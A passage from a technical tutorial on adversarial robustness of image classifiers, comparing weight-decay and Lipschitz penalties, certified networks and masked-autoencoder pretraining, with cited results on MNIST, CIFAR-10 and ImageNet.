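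From these results, Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, because it protects moderately against several attacks and degrades gradually. They argue the same for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Preferring weight decay is reasonable when the threat is unknown, but if the threat is an $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.25, FGSM training does better in their own results.

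### Setting the norm and the strength

The threat model determines which norm of the weights to hold down.

| What the attacker may do | What sets the distance | Penalty to try |
|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel slightly ($L_\infty$) | $\lVert w\rVert_1$ | L1 |
| Make a change of limited Euclidean length ($L_2$) | $\lVert w\rVert_2$ | L2 |
| Make a change of limited total size ($L_1$) | largest single weight | a cap on each weight |
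| Replace $k$ pixels | sum of the $k$ largest weights | L2 or a cap, not L1 |

Matching the norms is a good starting point, but it is not always best, because the penalty also affects clean accuracy. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the error of linear classifiers under $L_\infty$ attack for different penalties, each at its best strength. The classifiers were adversarially trained as well as penalised, and the inputs were high-dimensional random Gaussian vectors. L1 beat L2 when training data were scarce and the attack budget was large. With as many training examples as input dimensions, the best exponent $r$ in the penalty $\sum_i|w_i|^r$ fell smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the budget grew. Real images are not Gaussian, so the calculation does not show where the change occurs for a given data set, but it justifies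 trying both penalties, and perhaps a mixture, when the budget is small.

No formula gives the right strength, so it is practical to train at many strengths and compare the results. The strengths should cover a wide range, as in Tanay and Griffin's experiments, which used 81 models for each pair of digits over eight powers of ten. For an L1 penalty on the average logistic loss, $\frac14\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_\infty$ is a natural upper limit, because all the weights are zero at that strength and above. For L2, the range can end once the boundary is nearly parallel to that of the nearest-centroid classifier. The penalty should apply to weights in pixel units but not to the bias, which should be refitted when the penalty is strong.

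Each trained model then gives one point on a plot of clean error against distance. The distance formula gives the distances for all held-out images at once, in the norm of the threat model, with misclassified images counted as zero. The median is a safer summary than the mean, but if the perturbation budget is already fixed, robust accuracy is more useful than either. A model can be discarded if another has both lower clean error and greater distance. This rules out every model with a weaker penalty than the most accurate one if they follow the pattern on the 3s and 7s. Szegedy and colleagues' three softmax classifiers show how steep such a plot can become. The last increase in the penalty raised the distance by 40% and more than doubled the clean error.

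The same plot should include a classifier trained on the worst-case loss. For a two-class linear model, a formula gives this loss, so training takes about as much computation as usual. This classifier is the natural first choice against a known $L_\infty$ budget, and a weight penalty is preferable only if it gives more robustness at equal clean error. Before choosing either, it is worth computing the distances in a second norm and the sum of the 20 largest weights relative to the typical score. Both checks take seconds and would have exposed the weakness that Galloway and colleagues found.

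## Choosing a weight penalty for a deep network

In a linear classifier, an L2 penalty improves robustness by rotating the decision boundary, and a formula gives the exact distances from inputs to the resulting boundary. There is no such formula for a deep network, and training can shrink its weights in many ways without moving the boundary.

### Smaller weights, same predictions

In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, halving one layer's weights halves the network's outputs, so halving the weights in all three layers divides the outputs by eight. The highest output is still the highest, so the network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples at the same distances. In a network with biases, the outputs scale the same way if the biases are also divided by two, four and eight in successive layers. Halving the weights reduces the L2 penalty to a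 quarter of its old value.

Smaller outputs raise the loss on images that the network classifies correctly, which stops training from shrinking the weights to zero. In a linear classifier, this conflict between the loss and the weight penalty rotates the decision boundary. The effect is weaker in a deep network, which can restore its output scale with a smaller increase in the penalty. Doubling the outputs of a single-layer model quadruples its L2 penalty. In a three-layer model whose layers have weights of equal total size, the weights need to grow by only 26%, which raises the penalty by 59%. With eight such layers, the weights need to grow by 9% and the penalty rises by 19%.

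Tanay and Griffin carry their linear analysis over to networks by writing the score of a two-class network as

$$s(x)=\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_2\; d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance at which the score would reach zero if it kept changing at the same rate. The length of the gradient takes over the role of the weight norm, and weight decay reduces it for all images together. They therefore describe strong decay as a simple form of adversarial training. But the gradient has a different length at every image, so a $\lambda$ that suits one image may be too weak for another. The boundary also curves, so the nearest adversarial example may be much closer than $d(x)$.

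Most modern image networks use batch normalisation, which further complicates the choice of penalty. This step shifts and rescales each unit's input to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Halving the weights that feed into this step halves both the values and their standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Decay on those weights therefore cannot change what the network computes, but it changes how fast the network learns. Doubling the weights halves their gradient, so one step of plain gradient descent rotates the weight vector by only about a quarter as much.

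Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect in networks with normalisation and instead sets the effective learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that without weight decay, the growing weights cut this rate to a tenth over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With decay, the rate stayed roughly constant within each stage of training, and this difference explained nearly all of decay's benefit on new images.

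Normalisation does not cancel the effect of weight decay on every parameter. The final layer usually has no normalisation after it, so decay there still limits the outputs. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that decay on the learned scales and shifts can regularise the network if no later normalisation layer undoes it. Anyone testing weight decay as a defence should therefore check which parameters the training code applies it to.

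### Two attempts on MNIST

Tanay and Griffin tested plain weight decay on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with all ten MNIST digits. They trained it once with $\lambda=0.0001$ and once with $\lambda=0.1$, keeping everything else the same. The network trained with $\lambda=0.1$ had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for $\lambda=0.0001$, and its training and test errors were almost equal.

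They took one image of each digit and used gradient ascent to make the network classify it as the next digit up (a 0 as a 1, and so on). Before attacking, they rescaled each network's logits so that its median confidence on the test set was 0.95. Otherwise, a difference in output scale could have made one network look harder to attack. Fooling the network with strong decay required changes with a larger $L_2$ norm, and these changes looked more like parts of digits.

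Ten images are enough to illustrate an effect but not to measure it, and Tanay and Griffin give no average distance or robust accuracy. The two settings are also further apart than they look. If the data had no influence, gradient descent with momentum $\mu$ would multiply the weights over $T$ steps by about

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda\,\eta\,T}{1-\mu}\Big).$$

The test compares substantial weight decay with almost none. With a learning rate of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and roughly 10,000 steps, the weak setting would shrink the weights by 0.5% over the whole run, and the strong one would shrink them by 99.3%.

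Goodfellow and colleagues had less success with an L1 penalty on a maxout network. Tanay and Griffin report that a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set, while smaller coefficients allowed it to train but gave no regularisation benefit. A coefficient of 0.0025 is too large for a network with many weights because the gradient of the data loss with respect to most of them is much smaller than that, so the penalty drives them to zero.

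The LeNet and maxout results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differed in the penalty, the architecture and what was measured. Strong L2 decay made one small network somewhat harder to fool without reducing its accuracy, while no setting of L1 decay was useful on another small network. Tanay and Griffin have found that decay helps less as models become more non-linear. They suggest that researchers may not yet have given enough attention to the scale of the logits during training, or that a penalty that works through the gradient at each image may be ineffective when the boundary curves so much.

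### Multiplying out the layer norms

The Lipschitz bound, the product of the layers' largest singular values, gives a more direct account of sensitivity than the size of the weights. For the eight layers of AlexNet, the figures that Szegedy and colleagues computed give

$$2.75\times 10\times 7\times 7.5\times 11\times 3.12\times 4\times 4\approx 793{,}000 .$$

The calculation leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which have bounds of their own.

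To turn such a bound into a statement about labels, one also needs the margin, the gap between the highest output and the next. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, give the certified $L_2$ radius as

$$R(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where $F_j$ is the output for class $j$ and $y$ is the predicted class. A change of length $\|r\|$ moves the list of outputs by at most $L\|r\|$. The gap closes fastest when the highest output falls and its rival rises by equal amounts, which accounts for the $\sqrt2$.

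With a margin of 10, AlexNet's bound certifies a radius of about 0.000009. The smallest change that an 8-bit image file can store, one level in one colour value, is about 440 times as large. Szegedy and colleagues' attack on AlexNet needed an average distortion of 0.0065, or an $L_2$ length of about 2.5. The length of the smallest adversarial change could be anywhere between 0.000009 and 2.5, so the large bound is almost no help in judging how robust AlexNet is.

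The product of the layers' norms is such a loose bound because it can be reached only if every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. Suppose the first layer multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they don't alter the length of any change.

A small bound, in contrast, is a guarantee. If $L=1$ and the margin is 0.5, no attack can alter the label with a change shorter than 0.35. Halving the weights of three layers divides both the bound and the margin by eight and leaves $R(x)$ the same, so lowering a network's Lipschitz constant with a penalty is little evidence of robustness unless the margins are also reported. Large margins are also little evidence without the constant. Brau and colleagues show a standard ResNet-56 whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image drops from 10.2 to zero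 within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with $L=1$ has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

The calculation must also include batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each unit's input by a fixed factor, the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation. Halving the preceding layer's weights doubles this factor, so a product that includes only the weight matrices can fall without changing the network's sensitivity.

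### Penalties on sensitivity itself

Szegedy and colleagues suggested, but did not test, penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound, which depends on the largest singular value of its weight matrix. An L2 penalty instead adds up the squares of all the singular values. It is therefore the same for a matrix with 100 singular values of 1 as for one whose only nonzero singular value is 10, even though the first never enlarges a change to its input and the second can enlarge it tenfold.

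Spectral normalisation controls the largest singular value by dividing the weight matrix by an estimate of it. The estimate comes from the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead add the penalty

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2=\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i(\sigma_i^2-1)^2,$$

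where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. It pulls all of them towards 1, so shrinking the weights further brings no reward. With a suitable step size, a singular value of 0.5 moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. Brau and colleagues note that training can afford only a few such steps after each weight update, so the matrices end up close to the target without reaching it. The penalty therefore does not fix the Lipschitz constant, and any benefit has to show up under attack.

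Another approach is to penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small change $r$ raises the loss by about $r^\top\nabla_x L$. The worst change within an $L_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$ therefore raises it by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q$, where $L_q$ is the dual norm, and training on

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_q$$

is a first-order approximation to adversarial training. The approximation has a loophole. Training can reduce the penalty by scaling up the logits until the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanishes, which leaves the boundary in place and misleads attacks such as PGD.

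Defensive distillation failed for a related reason. It trained a network with the logits divided by a large constant and removed the division afterwards, which made the logits much larger. Wiyatno and colleagues describe it as the best defence of its time and note that Carlini and Wagner broke it within a year.

A penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, avoids this loophole but has the opposite one. Training can reduce the penalty by scaling the logits down, which the classification loss only partly counteracts. Dividing each image's margin by the length of the margin's gradient provides a check on either penalty, because scaling the logits does not change this ratio.

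Even a good ratio describes only the immediate surroundings of an image. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, cite a bound that shows the role of curvature. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that an attack needs, $g$ the gradient of the loss, and $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss at the image. If the loss is roughly quadratic nearby, the shortest successful change satisfies

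$$\|r\|\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

With $c=1$ and $\|g\|=10$, the bound is 0.08 for a curvature of 10 and zero for a curvature of 50. A penalty on the gradient alone can therefore leave an image unprotected if the loss curves sharply upwards near it.

### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio built a Jacobian penalty into their Deep Contractive Network, which extends the contractive autoencoder to classifiers. They wanted to penalise the derivatives of the final output with respect to the image, but found this too expensive, so they penalised each layer separately:

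$$\sum_{i}\Big(L(t^{(i)},y^{(i)})+\sum_{j=1}^{H+1}\lambda_j\Big\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(i)}}{\partial h_{j-1}^{(i)}}\Big\|_F\Big).$$

Here $t^{(i)}$ is the correct label of training image $i$, $y^{(i)}$ is the network's output, $H$ is the number of hidden layers, and $h_j^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $j$, with $h_0^{(i)}$ the image. For a ReLU layer, the derivatives are the weights into the units that are active for that image. The layer's penalty is then the square root of the sum of those squared weights, so it closely resembles L2 decay but leaves out the weights into inactive units.

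They applied the penalty to their four MNIST models and attacked them as before.

| Model | Clean error without penalty | Clean error with penalty | Distortion without penalty | Distortion with penalty | Gain in distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 | 27% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 | 17% |
| Softmax on an autoencoder | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 | 8% |
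| Convolutional network | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 | 12% |

With the penalty, all four models end up between 0.102 and 0.107, so the ones that started lowest gained the most. The autoencoder model gained the least, but its accuracy did not fall. Clean error rose by a quarter to a third in the other three.

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input and every hidden layer during training is simpler than the contractive penalty and achieved four-fifths of its gain in distortion. The noise raised the distortion of the larger fully connected network from 0.087 to 0.099, with the same 2.0% clean error as the contractive version. The similar results make sense because training on very small noise is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian. Combining the penalty with noise on the input gave a distortion of 0.108 and a clean error of 2.2%.

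Gu and Rigazio measured these gains of 8% to 27% with their own simplified L-BFGS attack. L-BFGS can overshoot by more than that, and did so by up to 30% in the DeepFool comparison. A stronger attack might confirm the gains or remove them, so they don't justify choosing this penalty for a deployed system. The same caution applies to any spectral, Parseval or gradient penalty without a certificate.

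### What certified networks reach

A robustness gain holds against every stronger attack if it comes with a valid certificate. To get useful certificates, a network needs a known Lipschitz constant $L$, usually 1, and a training loss that encourages large margins. Many designs guarantee the constant by building each layer from an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any change to its input. The loss can be ordinary cross-entropy, computed after subtracting $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ from the correct class's output, so that this output has to exceed every other by enough to certify a radius of $\varepsilon$.

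*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares its design with earlier ones, including BRONet from 2025. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated $L_2$ radius. "Extra data" means training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Images | Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
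| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz penalty in the loss | yes | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (2026) | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
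| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has two billion weights, over 20 times as many as BRONet. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, classifies 41.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certifies 22.4%. An earlier design reached 14.2% at that radius.

The Lipschitz penalty row is the best evidence here that penalising the weights can work in a deep network. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within 0.3 points of BRONet's at both radii, even though its constraint is only a term in the loss. Unlike weight decay, the penalty acts on the Lipschitz constant and is used with a loss that requires margins, so shrinking all the weights together brings no benefit.

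Training for a larger certified radius lowers clean accuracy. The earlier AOL design certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255 without extra data, more than LipNeXt does, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Extra data helps all these networks, though with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

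The radii are $L_2$ lengths, and they are small compared with the perturbations used in $L_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 108/255 covers a change of about 2/255 to every value, a quarter of the usual $L_\infty$ budget. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, even a radius of 1 covers a change of less than 1/255 per value. These networks suit cases where robustness must be proved and the attacker has a small $L_2$ budget.

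The proof also fails if $L$ is underestimated. The power method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an $L$ and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which a flawed certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58% of images. Transformers, now widely used in image recognition, pose a different problem because their attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

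### Weight decay against black-box attacks

Zimmer and Karame studied how ordinary training settings affect attackers who cannot see the weights. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time, and attacked 1,000 images within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. For the transfer attack, they built adversarial examples on ten other models trained with default settings. For the query attack, they used Square Attack with 500 queries per image, a tenth of what AutoAttack allows. The table shows some of their weight-decay results for a single network, averaged over three training runs.

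| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.000008 | 89% | 18% | 23% |
| 0.00008 | 94% | 1% | 34% |
| 0.0005 (default) | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.008 | 84% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |

Very weak decay helped against the transfer attack, and the default gave no protection. Zimmer and Karame conclude that stronger decay instead gives more robustness against the query attack. For a single network, the evidence is weak, because accuracy under the query attack moves between 23% and 34% with no clear direction and then halves at the strongest settings. The trend is clearer in ensembles of three networks, each trained on a different third of the data. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.000001 to 0.0005 in these ensembles lifted accuracy under the query attack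 from 35% to 46%, though clean accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%.

The learning rate had a clearer effect. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised a single network's accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but cut its accuracy under the query attack from 26% to 13% and its clean accuracy from 95% to 83%. Weaker decay acted much like a lower learning rate against the transfer attack, as one would expect since ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation.

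Zimmer and Karame explain the contrast through smoothness. A low learning rate produces a network whose loss changes more abruptly with the input, so its gradients point in different directions from those of the attacker's models. The median cosine similarity between the two sets of gradients was about 0.25 at high learning rates and close to zero at low ones, where the gradients were nearly perpendicular. Adversarial examples made for the attacker's models therefore transfer badly. But the abruptness also brings the decision boundary closer to the input, which helps a query attack because it searches for the target's own boundary.

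The improved resistance to transfer attacks therefore comes mostly from differences between the defended models and the attacker's. The attacker's models always used the default settings, and an attacker who also trained some with weak decay or a low learning rate might regain much of the lost success rate. The study includes no white-box attack, which would better test whether adversarial examples now lie further from the original inputs.

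Tuning the learning rate, decay, momentum and batch size together produced a single network with 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The earlier runs averaged 92%, 8% and 28% respectively, so almost all of the improvement was against the transfer attack.

### Signs of a penalty set too low or too high

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. By the shrinkage formula above, a full run at Zimmer and Karame's default of 0.0005 has an exponent of about 16, while Tanay and Griffin's strong setting of 0.1 has an exponent of 5, so the smaller $\lambda$ gives about three times the total decay. It is therefore better to copy the whole schedule than $\lambda$ alone. Another option is to match the exponent as a starting point and then train at values of $\lambda$ several powers of ten apart.

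| What to check | Penalty too low | Penalty too high |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test error | Training error near zero, test error clearly higher | Both high and nearly equal |
| Logits | Very large, with confidence near 100% even on errors | Nearly equal for all classes |
| Size of the weights | Still growing late in training | Whole filters or layers near zero |
| Attack results | PGD fails, but succeeds after dividing the logits by a constant | Robust accuracy falls along with clean accuracy |

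The penalty was too strong for the maxout network with over 5% training error and for the ResNet-18 networks whose clean accuracy fell to 84% and 79%. The LeNet with $\lambda=0.0001$ had a gap between training and test error, which suggests that its penalty was too weak.

In networks with batch normalisation, a poorly chosen penalty affects the speed of learning. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) describes both extremes. With too little decay, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero, so training stalls. With too much, the weights shrink towards zero and the effective learning rate grows until the gradients overflow and training fails. Adjusting the learning rate may fix either problem, so it is worth trying a few learning rates at each $\lambda$ before attributing a change in robustness to the penalty.

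## Pretraining the classifier's encoder as an autoencoder

A weight penalty acts throughout the classifier's training, whereas autoencoder pretraining only sets the encoder's initial weights. Pretraining uses no labels, and training then continues with an ordinary classification loss, so any gain in robustness has to come from the features that pretraining left in the encoder.

The frozen autoencoder model of 2013 was harder to fool than two small networks trained only on labels. But for modern networks classifying photographs, reconstruction pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning gives no robustness at the usual perturbation budgets, and at very small budgets it can leave a classifier easier to fool than supervised training does.

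### From autoencoder to classifier

The encoder $f$ first learns to reconstruct unlabelled images, for 800 epochs in the main ImageNet experiments below. A classification layer with new weights $W$ then replaces the decoder, and the encoder either stays frozen or changes along with $W$. If $\theta_0$ stands for the encoder's weights after pretraining, training on the labels solves one of two problems:

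$$\text{frozen:}\;\min_{W}\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(Wf_{\theta_0}(x),y\big),\qquad \text{fine-tuned:}\;\min_{W,\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(Wf_{\theta}(x),y\big)\;\text{ starting from }\theta=\theta_0 .$$

The fine-tuning loss has no term that keeps the encoder near its starting point $\theta_0$, so how far the weights move depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Engineers often give early layers a lower learning rate than late ones. If the rate is multiplied by 0.75 with each layer back from the last, the first of twelve layers has about 4% of the last layer's rate.

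LoRA and BitFit are compromises between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices, while BitFit changes only the biases.

### Reconstruction and sensitivity to small changes

Pretraining is expected to make the classifier robust because reconstruction should teach the encoder how real images vary. Its features should then barely respond to other changes, and training on labels should preserve this insensitivity.

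The argument is strongest for a linear autoencoder with a bottleneck. Leaving a direction out of the features increases the mean squared reconstruction error by the variance of the training images along that direction, so an autoencoder with $k$ features keeps the $k$ directions of greatest variance. Changing an image along any other direction doesn't affect the features. For example, if images have variances of 4, 1 and 0.01 along three directions, an autoencoder with two features drops the third. This adds only 0.01 to the error, and an attacker gains nothing by changing an image along that direction.

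But the label may depend on the third direction. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) describes classifiers trained on images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, after projection onto either the high-variance or the low-variance directions. The low-variance projections still contained information about the labels. A deep autoencoder learned the high-variance directions first and, if training ran long enough, learned the directions most useful for classification last. Accuracy therefore depends partly on directions in which real images differ little. A small change along these directions is large compared with natural variation. In the example, a change of 0.2 along the third direction is two standard deviations.

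Masked autoencoders learn something about classes without labels. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, found that the features of different classes become easier to separate from layer to layer, and that the fine-tuned classifier performs well on blurred and partly covered images. But these distortions were not designed to mislead the classifier, so, as with random noise, tolerating them is only weak evidence that it would resist attacks.

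Whether the features ignore other changes is more doubtful. Modern encoders often have no bottleneck. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer common in this research, cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and computes 768 features for each. That makes 150,528 features, exactly as many as there are pixel values. Suppose that some decoder $g'$ could restore both an image and its altered copy from their features, and that its output changed by at most $\kappa$ per unit change in the features. Then

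$$\|r\|\approx\|g'(f(x+r))-g'(f(x))\|\le\kappa\,\|f(x+r)-f(x)\| ,$$

so the change $r$ would shift the features by at least about $\|r\|/\kappa$. The better the features preserve every detail of an image, the more of a perturbation they preserve too.

Denoising should help here, since the decoder has to return the clean image whatever the noise. You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, argue that it makes the features themselves insensitive to noise. They assume that a second decoder $g'$ can restore a clean image from its features, and substitute this into the denoising loss:

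$$D\big(g(f(x+\sigma\epsilon)),\,x\big)\approx D\big(g(f(x+\sigma\epsilon)),\,g'(f(x))\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two images and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The right-hand side compares the features of the noisy image with those of the clean one, so reducing it should bring them together. However, the comparison goes through two different decoders, which can produce the same image from different features.

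The loss also averages over random noise, so it barely reflects the encoder's sensitivity in the worst direction. For small noise, the average squared shift in the features is $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the encoder's sensitivity along the $i$th direction. If there are 150,528 directions, each with a sensitivity of 1, and one of them rises to 100, this average grows by less than 7%. But an attacker who finds that direction can shift the features 100 times as far as before.

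*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) proves that the extra classification loss under attack is bounded if the features of attacked images stay close enough to those of the originals. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee such a bound. In the paper's counterexample, an autoencoder reconstructs clean images perfectly and attacked images almost perfectly, yet a classifier that receives the reconstructions has a high loss under attack. The counterexample is artificial, since its classifier is built to fail just beside each data point, so it shows that this failure is possible but not that it is common.

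### Fine detail and the pixel target

Reconstructing pixels may even reduce robustness. A pixel loss penalises errors in a leaf's texture as well as its outline, so training favours an encoder that keeps detail not needed to identify the object. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, describe this in terms of frequency. Low frequencies are an image's broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are its fine textures and noise. The usual attacks on photographs mostly alter medium and high frequencies, so a classifier that relies on those frequencies should be easier to fool.

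*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found a similar difference, though it did not study attacks. Transformers pretrained by filling in hidden patches relied more on high frequencies and texture, while those pretrained by contrastive learning relied more on low frequencies and shape. Contrastive learning trains a model to give matching features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images.

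This seems to conflict with the finding that autoencoders learn high-variance directions first, because in photographs those are mostly low frequencies. One possible explanation is long training, which gives the network time to learn fine detail. Another is the masked autoencoder's target, since He and colleagues subtract each patch's mean brightness and divide by its standard deviation before measuring the error. A patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 0.01 is therefore magnified 100 times, and its faint grain counts as much as the pattern of a high-contrast patch. Standardising pixels caused a similar problem for the linear classifiers of Tanay and Griffin.

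### One network after five kinds of pretraining

Huang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, using ViT-B/16 for every model. They compared a supervised baseline with four pretraining methods that use no labels, each followed by 100 epochs of supervised fine-tuning. The masked autoencoder hides patches of the image and predicts their pixels. BEiT and PeCo also hide patches, but they predict each patch's entry in a codebook learned by a separate autoencoder. Two patches that differ only in grain can share an entry, so the network gains less from telling them apart. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method without a decoder.

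The table gives accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks, with 20 steps for PGD.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

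The masked autoencoder had higher clean accuracy than the supervised baseline, but only about a quarter of the baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5/255. It was the worst model, or tied for worst, in every attack column. The ranking of the other models depends on the attack. PeCo was five points more accurate than the supervised baseline under PGD but two points less accurate under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have been misleading about PeCo.

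These budgets are tiny. Rounding an attacked image to 8-bit values would remove any change smaller than 0.5/255. At 1/255, one full 8-bit step, AutoAttack reduced every model's accuracy to less than 0.5%. The comparison shows which pretraining makes the network more fragile, but none of the five models is robust in any practical sense.

Huang and colleagues also ran $L_2$ attacks. Under AutoAttack at the smaller of two settings, the masked autoencoder, which predicts pixels, had 5.9% accuracy and the supervised baseline had 13.7%. BEiT and PeCo, which predict codebook entries, reached 19.2% and 15.9%, although both had done worse than the baseline under $L_\infty$. Predicting codebook entries was therefore not consistently better or worse than supervised training, while predicting pixels gave the lowest accuracy in both norms.

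To test the frequency explanation, they removed the higher frequencies from clean images with filters of several widths. The masked autoencoder lost more accuracy than the other models, so it depended more on those frequencies. They also computed the gradient of the classification loss with respect to each frequency of the image, and the masked autoencoder had relatively large gradients at medium and high frequencies. Both results fit the explanation, but neither shows that this dependence causes the extra errors under attack.

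Huang and colleagues provided better evidence by changing the training target. They kept the pixel loss and added a perceptual loss, which compares a small pretrained transformer's features for the reconstruction and the original.

| Images | Budget | Clean, pixels only | Clean, with perceptual loss | AutoAttack, pixels only | AutoAttack, with perceptual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 83.6% | 83.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
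| DTD (textures) | 4/255 | 72.4% | 75.9% | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4/255 | 81.8% | 82.1% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

Robustness rose on all three datasets without a loss of clean accuracy, which suggests that the pixel target was part of the problem. However, the gain may come partly from what the small transformer had already learned. Accuracy on adversarial examples is still far too low to rely on.

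Fine-tuning may also explain the masked autoencoder's weakness. Huang and colleagues found that an attack disturbed its last three layers much more than those of BEiT or PeCo, but affected the earlier layers of all three models similarly. They suggest that fine-tuning has to change the last layers more when a model was pretrained to reconstruct pixels. They also note that engineers often fine-tune masked autoencoders with higher learning rates in the pretrained layers. If they did this in their own experiments, part of the difference comes from the fine-tuning recipe. They do not report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

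### Masking and denoising at a larger budget

You et al. compared masking with denoising as pretraining tasks, testing the models against adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, a common budget for ImageNet. For the denoising versions, they replaced the hidden patches in two masked-image methods, the masked autoencoder and SimMIM, with Gaussian noise and left the rest of the pretraining recipe unchanged. All four models are ViT-B/16 networks, pretrained for 800 epochs and fine-tuned for 100.

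| Pretraining | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 83.1% | 28.3% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Its denoising version | 82.6% | 31.7% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| SimMIM | 83.6% | 30.4% | 1.13% | 0.00% |
| Its denoising version | 82.8% | 31.9% | 2.02% | 0.00% |

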